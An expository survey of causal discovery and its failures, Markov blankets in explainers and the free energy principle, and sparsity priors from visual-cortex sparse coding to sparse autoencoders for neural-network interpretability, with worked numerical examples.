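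Suppose the workload rises for a moment and the engine slows. The lower speed moves the arms, the arms change the steam supply, and the steam changes the speed at the next moment. A chain of causes runs from the brief change in workload to the speed at every later time. But the speed eventually returns to normal, and it then no longer correlates with the change in workload.

Unlike in the triangle, no second route offsets the first here. Each link in the chain produces a correlation, but the influence fades along the way. The failure also doesn't depend on exact values. If the governor removes 10% of the remaining disturbance at each step, less than 0.003% is left after 100 steps, and very little would be left if it removed 8% or 12%. The argument that cancelling values have zero probability therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure, which Weinberger expects to be widespread.

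In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) argues that homeostatic systems do not undermine causal discovery, because the right graph depends on the time scale. His example is a bathtub. Suppose water flows in at 10 litres a minute, and the outflow depends on drain size and water depth. Doubling the drain size raises the outflow to 20 litres a minute, and the depth then falls until the outflow is back at 10. In measurements taken after the water has settled, drain size and outflow are independent. A graph with no arrow between them is correct about the long run, although it would be wrong about the first few minutes.

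The governor also needs two graphs. In the short run, engine speed determines the angle of the arms. Once the engine has settled, the workload determines how much steam it needs, the steam supply determines the angle, and the angle determines the speed. A lasting increase in workload lowers the speed somewhat, although the governor is often described as keeping the speed constant. Weinberger thinks its more important function is to match the steam supply to the workload, and these two are correlated.

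This reply works for a researcher who knows which time scale the data describe and asks only about that one. Andersen doubts that researchers usually know this. If a process recovers from a disturbance in 50 milliseconds and an instrument takes a reading every 500, the variables will look independent in the data whether or not one influences the other in the short run. Weinberger himself notes that PC, given data from a settled system, can find only the long-run graph. That graph does not indicate that some interventions would make it false. For example, if someone held the bath's depth fixed with a hose, a larger drain would permanently increase the outflow.

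Slow sampling can also hide a link in a system that doesn't regulate anything, as it did for Granger causality. Kennaway's example is a capacitor, whose current is proportional to how fast the voltage across it changes. He proves that a bounded, smoothly varying quantity has zero correlation with its own rate of change over a long period. Frequent measurements would still reveal the relation between voltage and current, but if the voltage varies randomly and the measurements are far enough apart, no statistical test can find it.

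### Effects that change sign

*When Dependence Disappears*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that non-linear systems can hide causes without a controller or finely tuned values. Its example is a predator-prey system with two phases. More predators mean faster growth of the prey population in one phase and slower growth in the other. If the system spends equal time in each phase, the two effects average out.

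For example, let X be the number of predators relative to its average, with variance 1. Growth is X plus noise in the first phase and −X plus noise in the second, where the noise also has variance 1. The correlation is 0.71 in one phase, −0.71 in the other and zero overall. An analyst who recorded the phase could analyze the phases separately and find the link, but the phase is often unknown.

Strictly, faithfulness holds in this example, because X and growth are uncorrelated but not independent. Extreme values of X go with extreme values of growth, and if X is normally distributed, the squares of X and growth correlate at 0.5. Only a test limited to straight-line relations would miss the link. The correlation is also near zero only if the system divides its time fairly evenly between phases. If it spends 60% of its time in one phase, the overall correlation is 0.14, which is easy to detect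 with 1,000 independent observations.

The paper concedes that exact cancellation is rare, and bases its argument on dependences too weak to detect. Its strongest support is a theorem about systems that mix thoroughly, as many chaotic ones do. In such a system, the present state provides less and less information about states further in the future, even if fixed rules determine every step. Two measurements taken far enough apart in time are almost independent by any test. The paper recommends convergent cross mapping and related methods, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

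### Violations that leave evidence

In a 2008 paper, Zhang and Spirtes showed that a violation of faithfulness can be detected from the data when no loop-free graph is faithful to the full pattern of independences. The violation in the triangle of X, Y and Z cannot be detected this way, because the false graph X → Z ← Y matches every independence.

Adding a variable to the triangle changes this. Suppose the direct route from X to Y runs through a measured variable W, so that the true routes are X → W → Y and X → Z → Y, and their effects cancel. X and Y are independent with nothing held constant, which suggests that W and Z are colliders. But X and Y are also independent when W and Z are both held constant, which would not happen if they were colliders. No graph can satisfy both, so the analyst knows that something is wrong. The ordinary PC algorithm would not detect this conflict, because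 it stops testing a pair after finding one independence. A more cautious version leaves some directions open and needs only the part of faithfulness that concerns directly linked variables.

Data from a thermostat can also contain evidence that indoor temperature is connected to heating and the weather. If there were no connection, indoor temperature would stay independent of the weather when the heating was held constant. In Kennaway's simulation, indoor temperature is the exact sum of heating and weather, so its correlation with the weather would be perfect under that condition. This check requires very accurate data, though. In a version where about a tenth of the variation in the weather went unmeasured, the correlation between indoor temperature and the sum of its two measured causes fell from 1 to 0.13.

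For triangles, a researcher can look for a variable like W along one of the routes and measure it. Spirtes and Zhang later developed a method that relies on a weaker assumption about triangles and, according to Uhler and colleagues, returns "undecidable" in some cases. It identifies fewer arrows than PC, but a researcher can see from the undecided ones where an experiment would be most useful.

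## Markov blankets in causal graphs, explainers and brain theory

An analyst who only wants to predict one variable needs just its Markov blanket rather than the whole causal graph. The blanket is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes that variable independent of all the rest. In a loop-free graph that satisfies the Markov condition and faithfulness, the blanket consists of the variable's direct causes (its parents), its direct effects (its children) and the children's other parents.

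### Good predictors that are not causes

Consider this graph:

G → A → T → C ← S

Let T be whether a person has a viral infection. Attending a gathering (G) can lead to exposure to the virus (A), and exposure can lead to infection. Both infection and smoking (S) can cause a cough (C). The Markov blanket of T is {A, C, S}, because A is T's parent, C is T's child and S is the other parent of C.

Smoking has no connection with infection in this graph, but it helps to interpret the cough. Suppose half of exposed people become infected, and 80% of people who smoke, have the infection or both have a cough, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among exposed people with a cough, 89% of the non-smokers have the infection but only 50% of the smokers do. The gathering is outside the blanket because attendance gives no further information about infection once we know who was exposed.

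The variables that affect infection under intervention differ from those in its Markov blanket. Treating the cough or quitting smoking doesn't affect infection, but cancelling the gathering does. If the gathering raises the risk of exposure from 10% to 60%, and 10% of unexposed people catch the virus elsewhere, then cancelling it cuts infections among those who would have attended from 34% to 14%. An explainer that presented the blanket as a list of causes would correctly include A, wrongly include C and S, and omit G.

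Predictions from the blanket can also fail after an intervention. If exposed non-smokers take a medicine that stops all coughing, a model fitted to earlier data will put their risk of infection at 18%, although half of them still have the virus.

The Grow-Shrink algorithm finds a blanket by adding any variable that still depends on the target given the variables already chosen, then removing any that have become unnecessary. In the example, it might add G early and drop it after adding A. It can add S only after C, because smoking and infection are independent until the algorithm takes the cough into account. The search relies on faithfulness, so it can miss a cause whose effects cancel.

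### A blanket around a network's prediction

Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, used Markov blankets to explain the predictions of graph neural networks. Their method needs no access to a network's internal workings. It generates its own data and analyses them in three steps:

1. It repeatedly picks nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, and records whether the prediction changes.
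2. It tests pairs of variables for dependence and discards the nodes that seem irrelevant.
3. It fits a Bayesian network to the remaining variables, using the Bayesian information criterion described earlier.

The second step avoids tests that hold other variables constant, because holding m yes-or-no variables constant takes 2ᵐ separate tests. Vu and Thai prove that the step still keeps the whole blanket if some loop-free graph matches the independences in the data exactly. In the infection example, the step would find that G, A and C each depend on T, then add S because S depends on C.

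An optional setting assumes that the prediction has no effects on other variables, which reduces the prediction's Markov blanket to its parents. This is reasonable when the network classifies a whole graph, because the method selects which features to replace and the prediction cannot influence that selection. The distinction between predictors and causes then largely disappears.

Replacing several nodes at once also reveals OR mechanisms, which Gem misses because it removes one node at a time. If the method replaces each of two redundant nodes half the time, the prediction changes in half of the trials where it replaces the first node and in none of the trials where it doesn't. The same holds for the second node, so both pass the dependence test.

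However, the method can miss nodes that matter only in combination. Suppose a network's prediction depends on whether two nodes have the same features. Replacing one node's features with the average breaks the match, but replacing both nodes' features restores it. If the method replaces each node half the time, the prediction changes in half of the trials whether or not it replaced the first node. The same is true of the second, so the dependence tests discard both, however many trials there are. Vu and Thai's proof doesn't cover this case because the data violate faithfulness. Replacing each node 30% of the time would expose the dependence, because the prediction would then change in 70% of the trials with the first node replaced and 30% of those without.

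PGM-Explainer also never changes the edges, so it cannot test a connection separately from the features of the nodes it joins. If all nodes have the same features, replacing a node's features with the average has no effect, so the method finds nothing.

Vu and Thai tested PGM-Explainer on synthetic graphs in which a node's correct label depended on its role in a small planted group. They designed one dataset so that no single neighbour revealed this role. PGM-Explainer was 95% accurate on it, compared with 74% for a method based on Shapley values and 61% for GNNExplainer. The accuracy measure counts every node in the group as part of the right answer, although Vu and Thai noticed that the networks sometimes needed only some of them.

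They also tested PGM-Explainer on a network that predicted which Bitcoin traders were trustworthy. They counted an account as an acceptable part of an explanation if it had given the trader a rating that wasn't negative. When each method named three accounts, 87% of PGM-Explainer's choices were acceptable, compared with 54% and 38% for the other two methods. This is a sensible standard for a plausible explanation, but meeting it doesn't show that the network used those accounts.

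### Blankets as the boundaries of organisms

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a much larger role in his free energy principle. According to this principle, if a system has a suitable boundary and its behaviour has settled into a stable statistical pattern, we can interpret it as making inferences about its surroundings. The theory divides the world into four groups of variables:

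- **External states**, y, are outside the system.
- **Sensory states** carry influences inwards.
- **Active states** carry influences outwards.
- **Internal states**, x, are inside the system.

The sensory and active states together form the blanket, b. For a cell, they might be states of its membrane. For the visual cortex, they might be activity in the retina and the movements of the eyes. The inside and outside must be independent given the blanket:

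p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) · p(y | b)

Free energy is a quantity from statistics that is unrelated to physical energy here:

F = −ln p(b) + D

The first term measures how surprising the boundary's current state is. D, which is never negative, measures how far a set of beliefs about the outside is from the true probabilities given b. For a fixed b, lowering F means improving the beliefs. Friston claims that a system's internal states behave as though they encode such beliefs and lower F.

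In 2013, Friston published a simulation of a Markov blanket forming in a "primordial soup" of particles that interact only at short range. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the interior and traced their parents, children and the children's other parents. These particles formed a layer around the eight, much like a cell membrane.

In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that this work conflates two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables in a model that helps with inference. A "Friston blanket" is a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. They compare the first to contour lines, which exist only on a map, and the second to rivers, which also exist in the landscape.

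Several choices in the simulation affect where the boundary lies. Friston counted electrochemical influences between particles but not mechanical ones, and he chose how many particles to treat as the interior. The membrane-like shape is unsurprising because particles that interact only at short range mostly influence their neighbours.

Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to show that even a correct blanket can be a poor boundary. Spinal neurons make the leg kick, and they fire in response to either a command from the patient's brain or a tap from a doctor's hammer. If the brain's command is the internal state, their firing is its child, and the hammer is that child's other parent. The hammer is therefore in the blanket, just as smoking was in the infection example, and Friston's scheme would make it one of the patient's sensory states.

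A more detailed model could put the stretching of the tendon between the hammer and the neurons. The tendon would then replace the hammer in the blanket, which seems more sensible. But this means the boundary depends on how much detail the modeller includes. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that treating a blanket as a real boundary requires a separate argument that the chosen model divides the world in the right places. If researchers already have that argument, the blanket may add little.

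Some defenders add that the system must minimise free energy. This requirement does not single out living things, because the mathematics also fits the Watt governor described earlier.

### How much the extra assumptions matter

In a commentary published with the article, Sprevak (2022) accepts that the extra assumptions are necessary but denies that they are arbitrary. People, cells and nations can all count as agents, and their boundaries overlap, so researchers have to specify which kind of agent they mean before they look for its boundary. Sprevak compares a blanket to an average, which is defined over numbers, yet people talk about their average coffee consumption without anyone objecting. This comparison suggests that there is only one concept of a Markov blanket, and that applying it to an organism requires choosing what to measure.

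*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) describes a continuum between using a Markov blanket as a modelling tool and treating it as a real boundary. A researcher can start with a purely statistical partition and gradually add the processes that maintain a cell's membrane, or the ways a body interacts with its surroundings. Each addition commits the researcher to more specific claims about real mechanisms. A blanket could come to represent a real boundary this way, but supporting that interpretation would take evidence about the added processes, not just independence in the data.

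Wiese (2022) replies that most philosophical arguments based on the free energy principle don't depend on finding boundaries. Their main idea is that internal states can represent probabilities about the outside world. Many other theories of mind also assume a boundary. This reply defends those arguments, but not the use of Markov blankets to discover where an organism or a mind ends.

Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono (2022) raise a different problem. Cells continually build their own membranes, but Friston's approach needs a blanket before it can describe what a system does. An explainer that starts from a fixed partition would therefore miss the process that creates and maintains that partition.

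### What the boundary's present state leaves out

The rule about parents, children and the children's other parents applies to graphs without loops, but an organism and its surroundings influence each other continually. Giving each variable a separate node at every moment removes the loops, but the blanket condition in the free energy principle usually involves only one moment. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, still states it in terms of the present blanket state.

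Suppose the boundary b is white noise that reaches both sides one step later:

x(t) = b(t−1) + e₁

y(t) = b(t−1) + e₂

If b and the two noise terms are independent and each has variance 1, the correlation between inside and outside is 0.5. Holding b(t−1) constant reduces it to zero, but holding b(t) constant leaves it at 0.5, because b(t) contains no information about b(t−1). An analyst who used only the present state of the boundary could therefore infer a direct link between inside and outside that doesn't exist.

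Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) give an everyday example. Suppose you memorise a phone number from a piece of paper, then put the paper in a box. You can no longer see the number, so the present state of your senses cannot explain why your memory matches the paper.

### Tests on simple linear systems

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that a physical boundary and a statistical one can each exist without the other. They used linear systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, all subject to random noise.

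In one system, the inside and outside influence each other only through the boundary, and every influence has a strength of −2/3. The equations give a correlation of 0.44 between inside and outside, and it is still 0.15 when we hold the present boundary constant. In this family of systems, the correlation disappears only at a few strengths.

In another system, the permitted influences have a strength of −1/2, and Biehl and colleagues added influences of about −0.08 along every route that the boundary should block. The inside and outside now affect each other directly, yet they are exactly independent given the boundary. This violates faithfulness and requires a precise value for the added influences, whereas the failure in the first system needs no such tuning. An experiment could detect the added influences by using interventions to hold the boundary fixed and disturb the external variable,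 then checking whether the internal one responds.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied a broader class of linear systems with weak influences between their parts. To a first approximation, the blanket condition holds. A more accurate calculation shows a remaining dependence wherever the same boundary state drives both sides. With one variable in each group and equal noise, the remaining correlation is roughly

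¼ × (effect of s on x × effect of s on y + effect of a on x × effect of a on y)

Here, s is the sensory variable and a is the active variable. The table applies the full equations to the four-variable layout. The last column shows how many independent observations a standard test needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

| Strength of each permitted influence | Correlation given the present boundary | Observations needed |
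|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | about 280,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | about 2,800 |
| −2/3 | 0.15 | about 330 |

A blanket can therefore be a good approximation when influences are weak, even if it is never exact. Aguilera and colleagues also identify exceptions, such as a ring in which influence runs one way, from outside to sensory to inside to active states and back. No boundary state in this ring drives both sides, and the formula gives zero. But when influences are stronger, the condition generally fails in the ring too. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) makes a similar case using two standard models from physics.

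The step from a blanket to inference also requires that certain circulating flows, which keep a system away from equilibrium, do not link the four groups. Aguilera and colleagues found that removing these flows forces the influences between groups to be symmetric, whereas organisms usually affect their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them. Biehl and colleagues found that a similar requirement prevents sensory states from directly influencing internal ones, which makes it doubtful that the sensory states are sensory at all.

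Even when the blanket and flow conditions hold, free energy may do little to predict what a particular system will do. The theory describes the average change over all the histories that could have led to the present boundary state, but an organism has only one history. In simulations by Aguilera and colleagues, a path calculated from these averages diverged from the system's actual behaviour. They compare this to claiming that a population maximises its fitness on average, which would not predict how an individual animal behaves.

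### Replies to the technical criticisms

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply that Biehl and colleagues mainly criticise early formulations, which had unstated assumptions and incomplete proofs. They accept that some of the circulating flows must vanish for a blanket to exist. That condition makes the theory more precise, but the theory then covers fewer systems. Biehl and colleagues say their criticism doesn't affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy, and they leave open whether the general theory can be repaired.

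Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, discusses two derivations by Aguilera and colleagues and considers them largely correct but not fatal to the free energy principle. He agrees that the usual version of the theory is unsuitable for certain simple systems, but conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time would restore its explanatory power.

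Virgo and colleagues also propose conditioning on the boundary's history. If all influences pass through the boundary, the inside and outside are independent given its entire past and present, apart from any correlation they had at the start. This works because internal states do not directly influence sensory ones, and external states do not directly influence active ones. If a boundary variable received input from both sides, it would be a collider, and holding its past constant could create a new dependence.

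This condition fits the phone number example, because your senses did register the number at some point, but it is much harder to test. Even one sensory and one active variable, each either on or off, have more than a million possible histories over ten time steps. No realistic recording would contain enough examples of each, so an analyst would have to assume how far back the boundary's influence reaches or what form that influence takes.

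## Sparsity priors and the shapes of concept they can recover

A Markov blanket shortens a list of variables by dropping those that add no information. A sparsity prior can also drop variables that matter, because it is a built-in preference for explanations with few active parts or few links. The most common version is the L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of a model's weights, multiplied by a constant λ, to its error:

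cost = average squared error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

A penalty on the number of non-zero weights would express the preference for sparsity more directly than the L1 penalty does. But that number changes in jumps, so it is hard to minimise through small adjustments to the weights. The L1 penalty changes gradually and still sets many weights to exactly zero.

### A real cause with a weight of zero

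Suppose y depends equally on two variables, so that y = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, and that x₂ = 1.1·x₁ throughout the data. Then y is always 1.05 times x₁, and any weights that satisfy w₁ + 1.1·w₂ = 1.05 predict it perfectly. The L1 penalty still distinguishes between them:

| Explanation | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| x₁ alone | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
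| x₂ alone | 0 | 0.955 | 0.955 |

With a small λ, the method selects x₂ as the only cause and gives it almost twice its true weight. An experimenter relying on this result would expect no change in y after raising x₁ by 1 with x₂ held fixed, but y would rise by 0.5. The method selects x₂ only because its values are larger, so it can fit y with a smaller weight. Rescaling both variables to the same variance beforehand makes them identical, and every way of dividing the weight between them then has the same penalty.

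When the two variables are exactly proportional, the penalty loses nothing, because the data do not identify the weights. But suppose x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ also contains some noise of its own, with variance 0.01. The correlation between them is then 0.996, and ordinary regression would recover both weights from enough data. With λ fixed at 0.1, the penalized loss is still lowest when only x₂ is used. Like the fixed penalty per arrow described earlier, this penalty causes an error that more data will not remove unless the analyst also reduces λ.

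### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists applied the same preference to parts of an image. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), assumed that the brain describes an image as a weighted sum of patterns, and that any one image needs only a few of them:

image ≈ a₁·φ₁ + a₂·φ₂ + …

Each φ is a pattern and each a is its strength in that image. Their algorithm learned the patterns by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, and got similar results with each.

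A model with a sparsity prior learned 192 patterns from small patches of ten photographs of natural scenes. Most of the patterns covered a small area and had a particular angle and scale, like those that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Principal component analysis, a standard method without a sparsity prior, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch.

Olshausen and Field also built artificial images, each from a few known parts. The algorithm recovered the parts even when they overlapped, so a sparsity prior can find the right answer when the data are sparse. The results on photographs show that sparsity is enough to produce patterns like those in the brain, but not that the brain uses it. The match was also approximate. The learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about twice as long for simple cells.

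### Neurons that respond to combinations

Sparse coding suits a view of the brain in which each neuron detects one thing. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex do not fit this view because they have mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* defines mixed selectivity as a neuron responding to a combination of variables, usually not as a simple sum of its responses to each variable.

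For example, suppose a monkey sees object A or B while doing task 1 or 2, and all four combinations are equally common. One neuron fires whenever the monkey sees A. Another fires for A in task 1 and for B in task 2. Each neuron fires half the time in both tasks, so a search for a "task neuron" would find nothing. But the task can be read from the two together, because in task 1 they either both fire or both stay silent, while in task 2 exactly one fires.

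Such examples led many neuroscientists to study population geometry. They treat the activity of a whole population as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and look at how the points for different situations are arranged. *Spaces in the Brain* describes the single-neuron and population views as equally valid, although in the population view one neuron's response may mean little by itself. Mixed responses let later neurons compute many different functions by adding up their inputs, and *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that they also make the code more reliable.

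Posani, Wang and colleagues looked for specialised groups among more than 14,000 recorded units in 43 regions of the mouse cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that the mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen. Neurons formed clear functional groups only in the primary sensory areas. Those areas include the primary visual cortex, where Olshausen and Field had proposed sparse coding, so the finding does not rule out sparse coding there.

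Those who argue that neurons are specialised cite cells in the rat prefrontal cortex that respond to confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, who co-wrote the study, answers that such studies typically use a single electrode, which can miss quieter neurons nearby. His co-author Stefano Fusi told the Zuckerman Institute that the field had spent decades "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". If so, the evidence for specialised neurons came partly from how researchers selected their data. Fusi also accepts that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

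### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in language models also often respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) therefore look for directions in a network's activations instead of individual neurons, and usually for many more directions than there are neurons. The standard design has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions. Training minimises

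cost = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

This loss is close to the one used in sparse coding. The main difference is that sparse coding searches for the best strengths separately for each input, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise doubling a direction and halving its strength would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. After training, researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it.

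The L1 penalty also makes active latents weaker than they should be, which harms the reconstruction. Several variants try to avoid this:

| Design | When a latent is active | What keeps the code sparse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its strength is above zero | L1 penalty |
| JumpReLU | Its strength is above a learned threshold | Penalty on the number of active latents |
| TopK | Its strength is among the k largest for that input | The fixed number k |
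| BatchTopK | Its strength is among the largest in a batch of inputs during training | A fixed average number |

### Where a latent can be active

Researchers often choose between these designs by how well each reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each design also restricts the shape of the concepts it can isolate.

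They treat the encoder as a projection. The encoder calculates one number per latent, then replaces this list with the nearest list in a permitted set. For ReLU, the permitted lists contain no negative numbers. For TopK, they also contain at most k nonzero numbers. Starting from (3, −1, 2), ReLU gives (3, 0, 2), and TopK with k = 1 gives (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with an on-off switch, which projects onto lists of zeros and ones.

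The permitted set affects a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is active. A ReLU latent with encoder weights w and bias b is active when

w·x + b > 0

The edge of this region is flat, which means a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. JumpReLU's threshold moves the edge but does not bend it. A latent in either design can therefore respond to a single concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

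A TopK latent is active when its value of w·x is among the k largest. Doubling x doubles all these values without changing their order, so which latents are active depends only on the direction of x from a central point, which the SAE can learn. Each latent's receptive field is a set of wedges that meet at that point. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways examples of a concept can vary).

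Neither assumption holds for every concept that researchers have found in networks. For instance, networks represent the days of the week in a two-dimensional space but may need only one dimension to represent whether a statement is true.

### Testing the assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, that can handle concepts with curved boundaries and different dimensions. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space. SpaDE measures the squared distance from the input to every prototype and turns these distances into strengths:

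z = sparsemax(−λ · squared distances)

Here λ is a learned scale. Sparsemax is a projection onto lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If the scaled distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the strengths are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If they are 0.1, 2 and 2, only the first latent is active, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. Because SpaDE uses distances, it can also separate two concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the centre.

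The first experiment represented six concepts as clusters of points in a plane. The clusters were 60 degrees apart and alternated between distances of 1 and 3 from the centre. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so no straight line can separate an inner cluster from all three outer ones. The researchers scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else.

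ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, although the clusters differed in angle. SpaDE reached 1 on both. A straight boundary that included one extra cluster could have scored about 0.67 on the inner cluster, so the boundary's straightness explains only part of the low score. All the designs could reconstruct the points well, so reconstruction error would not have revealed the problem.

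In a summary of the work, Hindupur and colleagues write that a latent will never activate for a concept outside its design's assumptions. The failure in their experiment was milder, because ReLU latents did respond to the inner clusters, but also to neighbouring ones. The code still contained the information, though no single latent isolated it.

The second experiment used five clusters with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs did so for nearly all clusters and settings. At one setting, SpaDE used a number of latents for each cluster that was close to that cluster's dimension. BatchTopK, which Hindupur and colleagues did not test, might reduce TopK's problem because it fixes only the average number of active latents.

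The researchers then tested a real network, a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar similar to English. They treated parts of speech as the concepts. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to bring its error below 5%. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores, which peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech.

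The last experiment used DINOv2, an image model, with photographs from ten classes. SpaDE had the best latents for every class and reached an F1 of 1 for some, including tench (a fish), a dog breed and petrol pumps. Within the classes, it also found latents for dogs' ears and snouts, fish fins and church windows.

These results are good evidence that the choice of SAE affects which concepts researchers find. They are weaker evidence that DINOv2 uses the concepts SpaDE found, because F1 measures agreement with human labels and these experiments did not intervene on the latents. SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts. In the first experiment it split one cluster in two. Hindupur and colleagues limited their study to concepts that exclude one another and do not claim that SpaDE is best for every purpose.

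### Broad concepts with gaps

The sparsity penalty would bias an SAE even if its encoder were perfect. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied an idealised SAE whose encoder always finds the best possible code, and derived conditions that its latents must satisfy when the loss is at a minimum.

One condition concerns broad and narrow concepts, such as dogs and labradors. Suppose a network represents every dog with one unit along a "dog" direction, and adds one unit along a perpendicular direction if the dog is a labrador. Two dictionaries, each with two latents, can reconstruct these activations perfectly:

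| Dictionary | Penalty for a labrador | Penalty for another dog |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "labrador" latents that add together | 2 | 1 |
| "Dog" latent and a separate latent for the whole labrador pattern | 1.41 | 1 |

The L1 penalty favours the second dictionary, in which the "dog" latent does not activate on labradors. Researchers call this feature absorption. Dorrell cites a real example in which a latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short". The gap comes from the SAE, but someone who inspected only the latents might conclude that the network treats "short" as an exception.

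Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that is active only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction. This result helps explain feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrow ones in a larger SAE. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded characters. If the larger SAE lacks the broad latent, that is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the broad concept.

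Because an SAE's latents cannot be negative, it may need two opposite latents for a quantity that varies in two directions, one for each direction. Dorrell showed that the idealised SAE uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise. This matches opposite pairs that other researchers had found in Gemma 2, a Google language model. The pairs disappeared when the researchers allowed latents to be negative.

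To test the theory, Dorrell examined an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents broke the condition on the training text, but some did on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. Researchers can therefore use the test to spot data that an SAE does not suit. Passing it is weaker evidence, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and the main test compared latents only in pairs.

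The theory also supports using SAEs when concepts are rare and vary independently of each other. Such concepts easily satisfy the conditions, so an SAE can recover them. This agrees with Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images.

### Dictionaries that are too small or too large

Researchers must choose an SAE's number of latents before training it. Some had hoped that a large enough SAE would reveal a network's true list of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether any size gives a list that is complete and whose concepts cannot be divided further.

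To test for completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carries information the smaller SAE lacked; if the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the angle between latents' directions as a guide. Latents in the larger SAE with no close match in the smaller one usually improved its reconstruction.

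One comparison used SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The larger SAE had 657 latents with no close match in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Both SAEs trained on 300 million tokens, so the smaller one probably did worse because it had too few latents, not too little data.

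Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give one to each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine latents, it can instead give one to each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, this reduces the L1 penalty for a blue square from 2 to 1.41, as it did for the labrador, but the latents no longer show that colour and shape are separate.

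To test whether real latents combine simpler concepts in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame and Germany, as well as words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

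This suggests that many latents are combinations, but it does not show that the parts are the network's basic concepts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and it has its own sparsity prior. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Dorrell's theory suggests that a larger dictionary will not resolve the question either. With no limit on the number of latents, the loss is lowest when each direction in the data, measured from a central point, has its own latent. Splitting then stops early only if many inputs share a direction. In a test on points arranged in a cross, an SAE with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

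### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts have no natural division into separate parts. Colours shade into one another, and the days of the week form a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for colours, days, years and temperatures lie along smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

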